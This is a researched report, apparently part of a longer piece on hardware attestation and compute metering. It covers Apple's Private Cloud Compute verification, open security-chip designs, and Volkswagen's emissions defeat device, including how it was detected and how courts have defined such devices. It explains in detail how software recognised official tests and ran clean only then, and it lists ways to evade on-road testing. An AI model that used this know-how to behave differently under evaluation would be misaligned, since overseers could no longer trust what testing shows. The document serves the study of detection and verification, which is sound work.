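Apple began in much the same position as Google. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and at first it ran entirely on servers with Apple-designed chips. In its 2024 announcement of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish the software image of every version in use. Apple records each version's measurements in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, and it publishes the image within 90 days.

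The phone checks the server's measurements against Apple's public log and sends data only if they match. Apple could still write a version that copied users' data, but phones would not send data to it unless Apple had listed it in the log. Researchers could then examine the image, or ask why it was missing. In Google's system, Google makes the comparison internally and the phone receives only the result.

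In October 2024, Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software in a simulated environment. It also released the source code for some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack on users' requests, and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover.

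The hardware is harder for outsiders to inspect. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and several of its teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then certifies the server's key. It is still the endorser in RFC 9334's terms, and it also wrote the phone's software. If Apple certified a key that it held outside the server, the phone could not detect it, though the observer makes this harder to arrange.

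Publishing a meter's firmware in this way would help outsiders check whether the software counts correctly, which a signature cannot prove. They could find a conversion factor that was too low. But they might find it late, because under a 90-day rule a company could finish the 60-day training run before it had to publish. A regulator could avoid the delay by demanding a confidential copy in advance.

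Apple's system also has an advantage over an ordinary meter, because phones withhold their data from any server running unlisted software, so such a server gets no work. A meter would only report, and the chip would keep training even if the regulator objected to the report. James Petrie's proposed licence scheme would come closer to Apple's system, since chips would eventually stop if the regulator did not renew their allowance.

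In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia's GPUs, Intel's processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware. It can add entries to the ledger but can't change existing ones unnoticed. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

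If a TPU meter had a second root of trust from a firm other than Google, a forger would need the help of two companies. Google has taken a step toward this with its TPU 8tx system, announced in November 2026, which combines TPUs with AMD processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's security technology checks the identity and configuration of each accelerator before giving it access to protected memory. AMD could perhaps vouch for which TPUs were connected to its processors, but it would still rely on identities that presumably come from Google, and it would not know how a TPU counted its operations. Google had not published key security details by mid-November.

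### Open designs and finished chips

Engineers have also tried to make the root of trust open to inspection. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Google contributed what it had learned from Titan. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into larger chips, such as processors and accelerators. Gloria Z notes that some such designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks.

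An open design would let a regulator's engineers read how the chip generates its keys, what it measures and when it signs, and look for mistakes and deliberate back doors. If the design is closed, they have to trust the manufacturer on all of this, because the root of trust is the only part of the device that nothing else measures.

However, the published design is a set of files, and the regulator has to rely on the chip made from them. Software converts the design into a layout of transistors, a foundry makes the chip, and a factory installs or records its keys. Someone could alter the design at any of these stages. A program's hash shows whether it matches the published file, but a chip can't hash its own transistors, and an altered chip could return all the expected answers. To compare the chips with the design, engineers would have to take samples apart and image them layer by layer,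 which destroys the samples and leaves the rest of the fleet unexamined. Gloria Z considers open designs a large improvement but describes fabrication and the supply chain as still quite opaque.

Even a chip that matched its open design perfectly would not prove that the count was right. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip, depends on another component to supply its measurements. Titan reads a processor's firmware before the processor starts, but it is not connected to the circuits that multiply numbers in a TPU. A meter's count would come from those circuits, or from counters next to them, and an open root of trust would sign it whether or not it was correct.

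## How Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test, and how it was caught

Volkswagen itself released the engine software in its diesel cars, and workshops could download it from the company's repair website, so a check of its signature and hash would have found nothing wrong. But the software compared each trip with the official emissions tests, and once a trip matched none of them, it switched to settings that let the engine pollute far more. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that contribute to smog, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

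Engineers at West Virginia University measured the excess emissions in 2013 by driving cars with instruments on board, and Volkswagen admitted the cause in 2015. Much of what is publicly known about the code comes from *How They Did It* (2017), a study by Contag, Li and colleagues, computer scientists in Germany and California. They found copies of the software on Volkswagen's repair website and on forums for car enthusiasts, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017).

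### A fixed test on rollers

A car model must pass a laboratory certification test before its manufacturer may sell it. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed speed, second by second, while instruments sample the exhaust. The main US test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h, with frequent stops. It begins with a cold engine and, after a ten-minute break with the engine off, repeats its opening stretch with a warm one.

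Regulators publish the speed profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. A manufacturer therefore knows in advance what a car's sensors will register during the test, including how far the car has travelled at each second.

The US also had shorter tests for fast driving and for driving with the air conditioning on, but these used rollers and published profiles too. Checks on cars that people already owned also followed published profiles. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the report on the West Virginia tests, explains that these checks were run on rollers and covered cars with at least 50,000 miles on them. US rules required on-road measurements for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

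### What low emissions cost Volkswagen

A diesel engine burns fuel with more oxygen than combustion requires. The excess oxygen prevents the catalysts used in petrol cars from removing NOx, so diesel cars need other equipment, all of which has drawbacks.

Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. This greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot, which a particulate filter has to catch. The filter clogs, and about every 500 km the engine has to run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to burn it clean. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard was 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road produced less soot, so the filter lasted longer.

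Some of the cars also had a NOx trap, a catalyst that stores the gas for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to empty the trap, which wastes fuel and makes more soot. Other cars injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the NOx. That method works better but is more complicated, and the owner has to keep refilling the urea tank.

*Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) estimates what a manufacturer could gain by neglecting these emission controls. For a two-litre car, a complete trap system costs roughly $360 and a urea system $800, so an inferior one that still works in the laboratory can save hundreds of dollars. Emptying the trap less often can improve fuel economy by 2 to 5 per cent. Engineers also spend less time on development, because they don't have to tune the engine for low emissions in every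 condition. Owners will notice fuel consumption, noise and slow acceleration, but they can't detect NOx.

### Starting every trip in test mode

Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts. The monitor checks whether the car's situation rules out an official test. If it does, the modify part changes the car's behaviour. In Volkswagen's cars, both parts were in the engine control unit, the computer that reads the engine's sensors and controls the fuel injection, the recirculation valve and much else.

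The monitor's output was a single variable, set to 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. Bosch, which supplied the control unit, called it the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documentation, and the customer was Volkswagen. The name makes some sense because injection affects how loudly a diesel engine knocks, and the earliest versions, from 2005, changed little besides injection. Those versions also contained no description of any test.

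The variable could become 1 only while the engine was starting. In one version of the software, the coolant, fuel and oil each had to be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every start meets those conditions, so a Volkswagen began almost every journey in test mode, with the settings it used in the laboratory.

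From then on, the software checked for conditions that would end test mode. One check used a timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point. Another used a count of engine revolutions, which Bernard and colleagues say reached its limit once the engine had run longer than the official test would take.

A much more precise check appeared in May 2007. The software measured the time since the car had first exceeded a certain speed, and the distance it had driven. It then looked up a lower and an upper limit on distance for that moment:

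lower limit at time t ≤ distance driven ≤ upper limit at time t

Each pair of limits formed two curves that enclosed one or more known tests. In the first 505 seconds of FTP-75, for example, a car covers about 5.8 km. Suppose the curves allowed 5 to 7 km at that point. A driver on a motorway at 100 km/h would have covered 14 km, and one in heavy traffic at 15 km/h about 2 km, so the software could rule out FTP-75 in both cases.

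The software recorded each profile that the car had strayed from, even briefly. Once the car had strayed from all of them, test mode ended, and driving at the test's speeds again did not restart it. The first version with curves checked five profiles. By 2009 the software checked seven, and later versions checked ten. The profiles covered American tests as well as the NEDC, then the European certification test.

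### Why the errors could be one-sided

If the monitor classified an ordinary trip as a test, the car ran clean for longer than necessary, which used more fuel and shortened the filter's life. The car could fail certification, however, if the monitor classified a test as an ordinary trip. Volkswagen could therefore tolerate many errors of the first kind but almost none of the second. Contag and colleagues describe such an error as one-sided, and starting in test mode was a simple way to achieve it.

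This made the monitor much easier to design, because it only had to detect something that could not happen during FTP-75 or any other test on its list, not identify FTP-75 with any confidence. It also meant that an outsider who measured a car's emissions during the first minutes of a drive might well have found the car clean.

The later profiles were much looser than the early ones. One of them fitted ten different tests, so it must have fitted a lot of ordinary driving as well. For three of these looser profiles, the software also checked the steering wheel, and ruled the profile out if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second. A car on test rollers has no corners to take, but a driver on a real street would usually make such a turn within a few minutes. Combining looser profiles with the steering check let Volkswagen cover more tests, probably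 including variations that an investigator might try, without leaving its customers' cars in test mode for long.

Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four versions of the software for the Passat, all apparently released on 3 December 2014, when California was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions. Bernard and colleagues write that Volkswagen added the check while it was proposing solutions to the American investigators. The date shows that Volkswagen was still refining the device when it knew that regulators were looking at its cars, though the date alone does not prove that these four versions were part of a proposed solution.

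### Two sets of engine settings

Many parts of the engine software changed their settings according to the acoustic condition. In test mode, the injection software added a fixed correction to the small "pilot" injection that comes before the main one. In normal driving, the correction was different and depended on engine speed. The air-control software used the acoustic condition to select a row from a table, which helped determine how much fresh air the engine should take in and therefore how much exhaust it recirculated.

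Over time the variable affected more of the engine. Bosch's documentation from 2005 listed only injection and fuel pressure. Some versions from 2008 added air control, the particulate filter and the urea system. By 2009 one version listed ten subsystems.

Bosch built the control unit and apparently wrote all of its code. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that car manufacturers wrote any. Volkswagen filled in the values: the time limits, the curves and the alternative engine settings. These values determined whether the device did anything. A manufacturer could disable a profile, for instance, by entering limits that no trip could satisfy. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had created the device and Volkswagen had enabled it.

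That conclusion depends partly on documents traded on car-tuning sites. The documents carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no signs of tampering, but the researchers could not be absolutely certain they were authentic. The researchers did confirm that the acoustic condition in the documents matched the code in the cars' software, which is good evidence of how the device worked. It is weaker evidence of who at either company asked for the device, and the contracts between the two are not public.

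### Three cars in California

European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded the European NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to road-test the same kinds of cars in the United States, where the limits were stricter. It hoped to use the results to persuade European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible.

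It asked for proposals in November 2012. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team had planned to work near the university and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California because it could get cars there. The move let it use the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later said that serendipity had played a major role.

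The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, a Volkswagen Passat with the same engine but a urea system, and a larger BMW, also with a urea system. It rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. None of the cars showed a fault code. A portable emissions measurement system made by Horiba continuously measured the gases and the exhaust flow in each car.

Between March and May 2013, the team drove the cars on up to five routes: a motorway in Los Angeles, a mountain road outside it, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. CARB tested the two Volkswagens on its rollers.

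| Car | NOx in the FTP-75 laboratory test (limit: 0.043 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below 1, except about 10 on the mountain road |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. The contrast with their road results is especially hard to explain away on the Los Angeles city route, because it largely followed the streets that engineers had used to develop the FTP test. The road tests also started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since a cold catalyst removes little NOx.

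Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, at first assumed that his team had made a mistake, according to *What the Volkswagen scandal says about the rise of Tesla* (Tillemann, 2015). But the team had run the portable instrument alongside CARB's equipment while the Passat was on the rollers, and the two agreed on NOx to within about 10 per cent over the three parts of FTP-75. The instruments and passengers made the Volkswagens about a tenth heavier than in the laboratory test, which could hardly have increased their NOx 15-fold.

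The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km in all. On average it emitted six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its urea system could work on the road.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone. In their report, they called the cars A, B and C, looked for technical causes such as the cleaning of the particulate filter, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. The university did not publicly confirm that the two worst cars were Volkswagens until after the scandal broke, when WVU Today published *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The measurements showed that something was wrong with two cars, but the cause could still have been a broken part or poor engineering. The BMW's results, however, made it hard to argue that no diesel could meet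 the American limit in ordinary driving.

### From the report to the admission

According to Thiruvengadam, the ICCT initiated the work. The university team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered its final report on 15 May. CARB, which had seen the Volkswagens pass in its own laboratory, took up the case together with the EPA.

According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen told the two agencies over the following year that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the high emissions. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to fix them. CARB tested cars with the new software, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. CARB then widened its tests to look for the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

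Volkswagen needed the agencies' approval to sell its 2016 diesel models, and the agencies made it clear that they would not give it until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed that all three generations of the engine's emission controls, including the improved urea system of the 2015 models, had a second set of settings intended to run only during certification testing.

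The EPA issued its notice on 18 September. It covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the joint announcement published by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. CARB sent the company its own letter the same day, and both agencies opened investigations. The device was in nearly half a million cars in the United States, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at 11 million.

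More than two years had passed since the road tests. The portable instruments had found the excess within a few weeks, and most of the remaining time was spent arguing about its cause. Nobody outside Volkswagen had read the software, so the company could offer one technical explanation after another, and CARB had to test each of them. Volkswagen finally admitted what it had done because the next year's sales were under threat.

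### What a scan of the software found

To find out whether investigators could detect such a device by analysing the code directly, Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches a firmware image (a complete copy of a control unit's software) for the characteristic pattern. It looks for code that reads two curves at the same point in time and compares both results with the same distance. It then checks whether a known emissions test fits between the curves.

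The researchers did not require the match to include the last tenth of a test, because some of Volkswagen's curves ended test mode slightly before the test finished. The extra pollution would probably have come too late to affect the result.

CurveDiff analysed 924 of 963 firmware images. Another 20 exceeded the seven-minute time limit, and 19 could not be processed. It found a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44 per cent of those analysed. Of these, 333 had at least one active profile. In the other 73, all the profiles had limits that no trip could meet.

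Contag and colleagues also found that the acoustic condition could affect exhaust gas recirculation in at least 268 of the 406 images, and in 247 of those they confirmed from the stored values that it did. Analysing a typical image took less than two minutes, which they estimate is at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

The 44 per cent is a share of software versions, not cars, and one version might run in a handful of cars or in many thousands. The images came from Volkswagen's repair website and enthusiasts' collections. Some with matching curves date from as late as October 2016, over a year after the admission. The researchers warn that further conditions may affect whether a device operates, so those dates do not prove that Volkswagen was still cheating.

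CurveDiff also finds only defeat devices built like Volkswagen's. It could not have detected the simpler timer in the Fiat 500X, which Contag and colleagues found by reading the car's documentation and code themselves. It would also miss a device that relied on temperature or air pressure.

Bernard and colleagues add that Felix Domke, the independent researcher who helped find Volkswagen's code, already knew to look for a comparison of distance with time. Without such a clue, an investigator has to search hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and an engine may change its settings for many legitimate reasons. Even after finding suspicious code, investigators still have to measure the exhaust to learn how much extra pollution the code causes.

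### Tests that manufacturers cannot predict

Soon after the notice, the EPA wrote to all car manufacturers to say that it was adding evaluations to its confirmatory tests to look for defeat devices, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. By 2019, the EPA and CARB were also testing cars in real-world conditions that no regulation prescribed, and they kept the exact method secret so that manufacturers could not prepare for it. Carder and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2016, with "surprise" speed profiles or ones that regulators would replace from time to time.

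Volkswagen's engineers could draw the curves only because they had the official profiles, and an unannounced test removes that advantage. But two laboratories may then no longer get the same result, and a manufacturer can complain that it did not know what standard it had to meet. The US agencies avoided much of this problem by keeping the published test for certification and using the secret ones to look for suspicious cars.

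In Europe, work on an on-road test had begun before the scandal. A European Commission working group had considered two kinds of test, one in the laboratory with random speed profiles and one on the road with portable instruments. The ICCT (2014) compared the road emissions of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km, and members of the working group supplied most of the European data. The European Union chose the on-road test, called Real Driving Emissions, and it became part of type approval, Europe's version of certification.

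Bernard and colleagues consider the test an improvement but list several ways around it. It applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and other conditions. The driver must begin in a city, continue on country roads and finish on a motorway, and software could recognise that order. Software could also detect the instruments, through a cable in the diagnostic port or the extra pressure that a flow meter causes in the exhaust pipe. A car with satellite navigation might recognise a popular test route. The limits were also looser, at 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre from 2017 and 114 after 2020, compared with 80 in the laboratory. The higher figures allow for errors in the portable instruments, but a manufacturer could deliberately use the allowance to emit more.

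Rules that applied from September 2020 also gave European authorities and their technical services the right to access the software when they approve a vehicle. Because such code is hard to interpret, Bernard and colleagues recommend starting with exhaust measurements.

Their screening method has seven steps. Investigators first choose a suspicious model, for example by using roadside sensors to measure the exhaust of passing cars. They use simple sensors to confirm that it passes the official test but pollutes more on the road, and then fit it with better instruments that are as independent as possible of the car's own electronics. The next two steps are detailed tests on the road and in the laboratory. Investigators make the road test more like the official one and the official test more like real driving, ideally changing one condition at a time, until the emissions jump. Finally, they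 analyse the data and ask the manufacturer to explain it.

Under this method, emissions that rise when a car leaves the official test conditions and fall when it returns may have an ordinary technical cause. If they stay high after the car returns, a defeat device is much more likely, because the engine is doing the same work as before with different results. High emissions in every condition, including the official ones, suggest a fault.

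A small change to the test conditions can be enough to expose a defeat device. In 2017, the magazine *Der Spiegel* and experts from the inspection company TÜV Nord investigated claims that Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche used a car's tilt to detect when it was on test rollers. They put a piece of wood under the stationary wheels, and the car exceeded the NOx limit by 68 per cent.

Bernard and colleagues tried their method on two Mercedes diesels and measured emissions of up to 20 times the limit in a laboratory test with a warm engine, freezing air and a different city profile. They suspected several defeat devices. They did not carry out the seventh step, because an outside research group cannot compel a manufacturer to answer its questions.

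## Which test-sensitive designs count as cheating

Volkswagen admitted that its software was designed around the official tests, but few cases are that clear. Engineers have legitimate reasons to make an engine behave differently in the cold or under a heavy load, and if the official test doesn't cover those conditions, the car may pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. In July 2026 an English judge ruled on which of these differences are illegal, and read the European definition of a defeat device much more narrowly than the EU's own court had.

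### From an air-conditioning switch to invented data

In the early 1990s, General Motors fitted Cadillacs with a new engine-control chip to correct a real stalling fault. The chip supplied extra fuel whenever the heating or air conditioning was on, and the cars then emitted up to three times the limit of carbon monoxide. The chip did not detect emissions tests, but the official test ran with the air conditioning off. In 1995 the company agreed to spend about $45 million, including an $11 million penalty and the cost of recalling 470,000 cars from model years 1991 to 1995.

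The next large case, in 1998, involved heavy-truck engines. Their software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which saved fuel but raised NOx emissions to as much as three times the limit. The official test lasted about 20 minutes and included little steady driving. Seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government over 1.3 million engines, at a cost of more than $1 billion, including $83 million in penalties. The settlements also required emissions measurements on the road, and West Virginia University developed portable equipment for them. Fifteen years later, the university's engineers measured a Volkswagen's emissions on roads around Los Angeles.

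Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. The European test lasted just under 20 minutes, so a timer like this outlasts the test without detecting anything about how the car is being driven. Germany's regulator objected to the car, but Italy's, which had approved it, disagreed. In 2017 the European Commission opened proceedings against Italy over its handling of the matter.

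A manufacturer can also break the rules by failing to disclose a setting to the regulator, whether or not the setting detects a test. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the US Clean Air Act. The government alleged that 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices. It also alleged that Cummins had not disclosed some of the emissions-control software in another 330,000 trucks, from 2019 to 2023. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing.

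Falsifying test data requires no special software in the vehicle. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a criminal conspiracy in a settlement worth $1.6 billion. Its engineers had altered emissions results, run tests improperly and made up figures for tests they never ran. An investigator would have had to repeat the tests or check the laboratory's original records to find the false figures, because reading the trucks' software would not have revealed them.

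### The American rule

US law starts with a broad category, the auxiliary emission control device. For cars, 40 CFR 86.1803-01 defines it as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. These devices are legal, and most cars have them. Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals* explains that they ease the controls when, for example, a car climbs a steep hill or pulls a heavy load.

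An auxiliary device is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver could reasonably expect in normal use. The regulation makes an exception if:

- the official test substantially includes those conditions;
- the vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than is required to start the engine;
- the device is only for emergency vehicles, and keeps them from losing power when they are responding to an emergency.

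This definition does not require an intention to deceive. The word "purpose" appears only in the definition of an auxiliary device, where it refers to operating the emission controls. The government could therefore treat the Cadillac chip as a defeat device even though General Motors had fitted it to stop the engine stalling.

Manufacturers must also list every auxiliary device when they apply for certification and state what it senses and controls. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, they must justify it and explain why it is not a defeat device. According to Scientific American, a company's lawyers negotiate the settings with regulators in secret, because a competitor could learn from the settings. Daniel Carder of West Virginia University told the magazine that a company would have "a leg up" if regulators approved its settings but not a rival's. He also said that when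 cars exceed their negotiated limits, the cause is often an oversight.

Volkswagen had left its extra devices off the list in its application. An omission is easier to prove than a defeat device because the agency only has to compare the software with the application. It doesn't have to measure the extra pollution or find out why an engineer chose a setting.

### The same words in Europe

The European definition of a defeat device, in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, takes most of its wording from the American one. Lady Justice Cockerill noted in the English judgment *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (2026) that legislators had considered a phrase about conditions "typically arising" in normal use. They chose the wider American phrase instead.

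But the European regulation combines in one sentence what US law separates into two. It defines a defeat device as an element of design that senses some parameter "for the purpose of" activating or adjusting the emission controls, and "that reduces the effectiveness" of those controls in normal use. This could mean that the purpose need only be to adjust the controls, as in the US, or that it must be to treat the test differently from the road, which would require a regulator to prove much more.

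The EU Court of Justice first ruled on the definition of a defeat device in 2020, in a case about a device that recognised the emissions test. It held that such a device is illegal even if the emission controls occasionally work just as well in ordinary driving. It also held that a manufacturer could not justify the device by saying it kept the engine from clogging or ageing, because those are foreseeable results of normal use.

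In 2022 the court went further in *GSMB Invest*, a case about a Volkswagen engine with a "thermal window", a range of temperatures in which exhaust gas recirculation works fully. The car met the emission limits only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The court held that the thermal window was a defeat device because European drivers normally encounter colder weather and higher roads. Under this reading, a design can count as a defeat device if it makes emission controls less effective in normal driving.

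The European regulation has an exception for protecting the engine and keeping the vehicle safe, but the court interpreted it narrowly. A device qualifies only if it prevents an immediate risk of damage or accident that would make the car dangerous to drive, and if no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. Even then, the exception does not cover a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving. In a later case, the court found that Volkswagen's replacement software contained a defeat device, even though it reduced exhaust gas recirculation by only 15 per cent between −9 and 11 °C.

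### The High Court's narrower reading

About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued more than a dozen manufacturers in England. The trial examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, with roughly 40 alleged defeat devices. The owners said about seven of the devices recognised the test. They described the rest as settings that made the emission controls work well in the test and less well outside it. Nobody alleged that any of the cars had Volkswagen's device.

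Cockerill found both sides' positions extreme. The owners' argument implied that a car had an illegal device if it reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10 °C. Every, or nearly every, diesel of the period would then be illegal. Some manufacturers came close to claiming that they could do as they liked if the car passed the test. Several also argued that lower emissions of other pollutants could make up for extra NOx, but she rejected that because the test has separate limits for different pollutants.

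In her judgment of 10 July 2026, Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense one or more parameters of the test or its boundary, and must have the purpose of making the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. "Boundary" extends the definition to devices that detect conditions associated with the test, such as its temperature range, without detecting the test itself, but these devices must have the same purpose. It was not enough for the owners to prove that a setting made the controls less effective on the road, according to the High Court's summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

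The judge had to follow the EU court's 2020 ruling because it predated the end of the Brexit transition period. She was free to depart from the later ruling in *GSMB Invest*, and did so because she thought the EU court had received wrong information. A national court had told it that diesel cars had to pass an emissions test at −7 °C, and the EU court treated this as confirmation that the NOx limits applied in the cold. But diesels were exempt from that test, which did not measure NOx anyway. The parties in the EU case had also agreed that temperatures below 15 °C were normal, whereas the English court heard days of expert evidence about weather and driving.

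This is a strong criticism of how the EU court reached its result, but weaker evidence that legislators meant the definition to depend on purpose. A court could accept the criticism and still choose the broader reading.

### The two devices that she prohibited

Only two of the alleged devices met her definition, one of them in a Mercedes. A wax thermostat normally keeps coolant out of the radiator until the engine reaches 95 °C, and the owners said that Mercedes' device kept the coolant artificially cool, which reduces NOx. The device worked only when temperatures and air pressure were in ranges that included the official test conditions, and a timer then switched it off. Constable's later judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (2026) describes how the length of the timer depended on the engine's starting temperature. At the temperatures allowed in the test, the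 timer ran slightly longer than the test.

Mercedes called no witnesses to explain its engineers' decisions, and its engineering expert could offer no credible reason for the design. Cockerill inferred the device's purpose from how it worked, the few documents available and the findings of Germany's regulator. Yet when engineers disabled the device and repeated the official test, the car's NOx emissions did not change materially. Mercedes had already removed the device through a software update in December 2015.

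The other device was in two Peugeot-Citroën cars. It split the main injection of fuel into two, which reduced soot and the noise of combustion. It started only when seven conditions were met, all of which coincided with the motorway section of the test, the most demanding part. A timer then limited its use. In road tests of all the cars with the device, it ran for one second. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but found that it was designed to give the greatest benefit in the official test.

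The two findings make her requirement of purpose easier to meet than it first appears. She did not need an email in which an engineer proposed to deceive a regulator, and an ordinary engineering benefit did not excuse the Peugeot-Citroën device. But both devices had timers and conditions that matched the test suspiciously well, and a setting that depends on temperature alone gives a judge much less evidence of purpose.

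### What the broader reading would have changed

Cockerill also decided what would have followed if she were wrong about purpose. Constable gives the number of alleged devices that would then have been illegal:

| Manufacturer | Alleged devices | Illegal on the narrow reading | Illegal on the broader reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
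| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

He gives no figure for Ford, although according to the High Court's summary each of the lead manufacturers would have had at least one illegal device. The owners' lawyers calculated that 12 of the 20 sample cars, instead of three, would have contained an illegal device.

Most of the allegations would still have failed, partly because she defined normal driving more narrowly than the owners did. They wanted it to include any temperature from −15 to 40 °C, but she limited it to 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and no more than 95 per cent of the engine's range of speed and torque (turning force). Others would have failed because the owners had not proved any reduction in effectiveness.

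### Less effective than what?

To establish a reduction, a court needs a baseline for the car's performance. The car's setting in the test does not provide a single baseline, because it can change during the test. In one of the Mercedes cars, recirculated exhaust made up between zero and about 45 per cent of the engine's intake over the course of the test. The emissions limit applies to the average over the whole test, so even a car that passes easily will exceed it at some moments.

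The experts also agreed that some variation is necessary. Recirculated exhaust contains little oxygen, and too much of it in very cold air can make the engine run unevenly or not at all. Carder, who gave evidence for the owners against Ford, accepted that a range of settings is reasonable.

The manufacturers proposed several measures, and Cockerill found difficulties with all of them:

| Measure | There is no reduction if | Main difficulty |
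|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Emissions on the road stay within the test limit plus an allowance for harsher conditions | The regulation for these cars set no allowance |
| Tailpipe | Turning the device on or off makes no significant difference to NOx from the exhaust | Many other things affect NOx, and isolating one device is slow and expensive |
| Testing out | The car would still pass the official test without the device | It says little about driving outside the test, where a defeat device does its harm |
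| Absolute NOx, for cars that inject urea | The system removes as many grams of NOx per kilometre on the road as in the test | An engine working harder produces more NOx, so the same number of grams may be a smaller share |

She thought extrapolation less imperfect than many of the alternatives. Later European rules for on-road tests use a similar allowance.

Measurement error made the comparisons harder. Two identical tests of one car on the same rollers can each be off by about 10 per cent. A car that emits 100 milligrams of NOx per kilometre might measure 90 one day and 110 the next, and an investigator could mistake that difference for the effect of a defeat device. The engineers had no time to repeat many of the tests. The cars were also old, and some may have had faults.

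### Responses, appeal and the trial on remedies

Mercedes welcomed the judgment but disagreed with the finding against it and was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Renault said it would try to recover its legal costs from the insurers and hedge funds that backed the claims, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*. The manufacturers together asked for more than £120 million in interim costs, and the owners warned that their insurance might not cover that amount, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

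Leigh Day (2026), one of the law firms leading the owners' case, emphasised that the court had found Volkswagen-style devices in other manufacturers' cars despite their denials. Its senior partner, Martyn Day, said Great Britain would become the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers could sell cars with many of the other devices. The owners did win the important legal point that a buyer can sue a manufacturer for damages over a prohibited device, even though the emissions rules are addressed to manufacturers and regulators.

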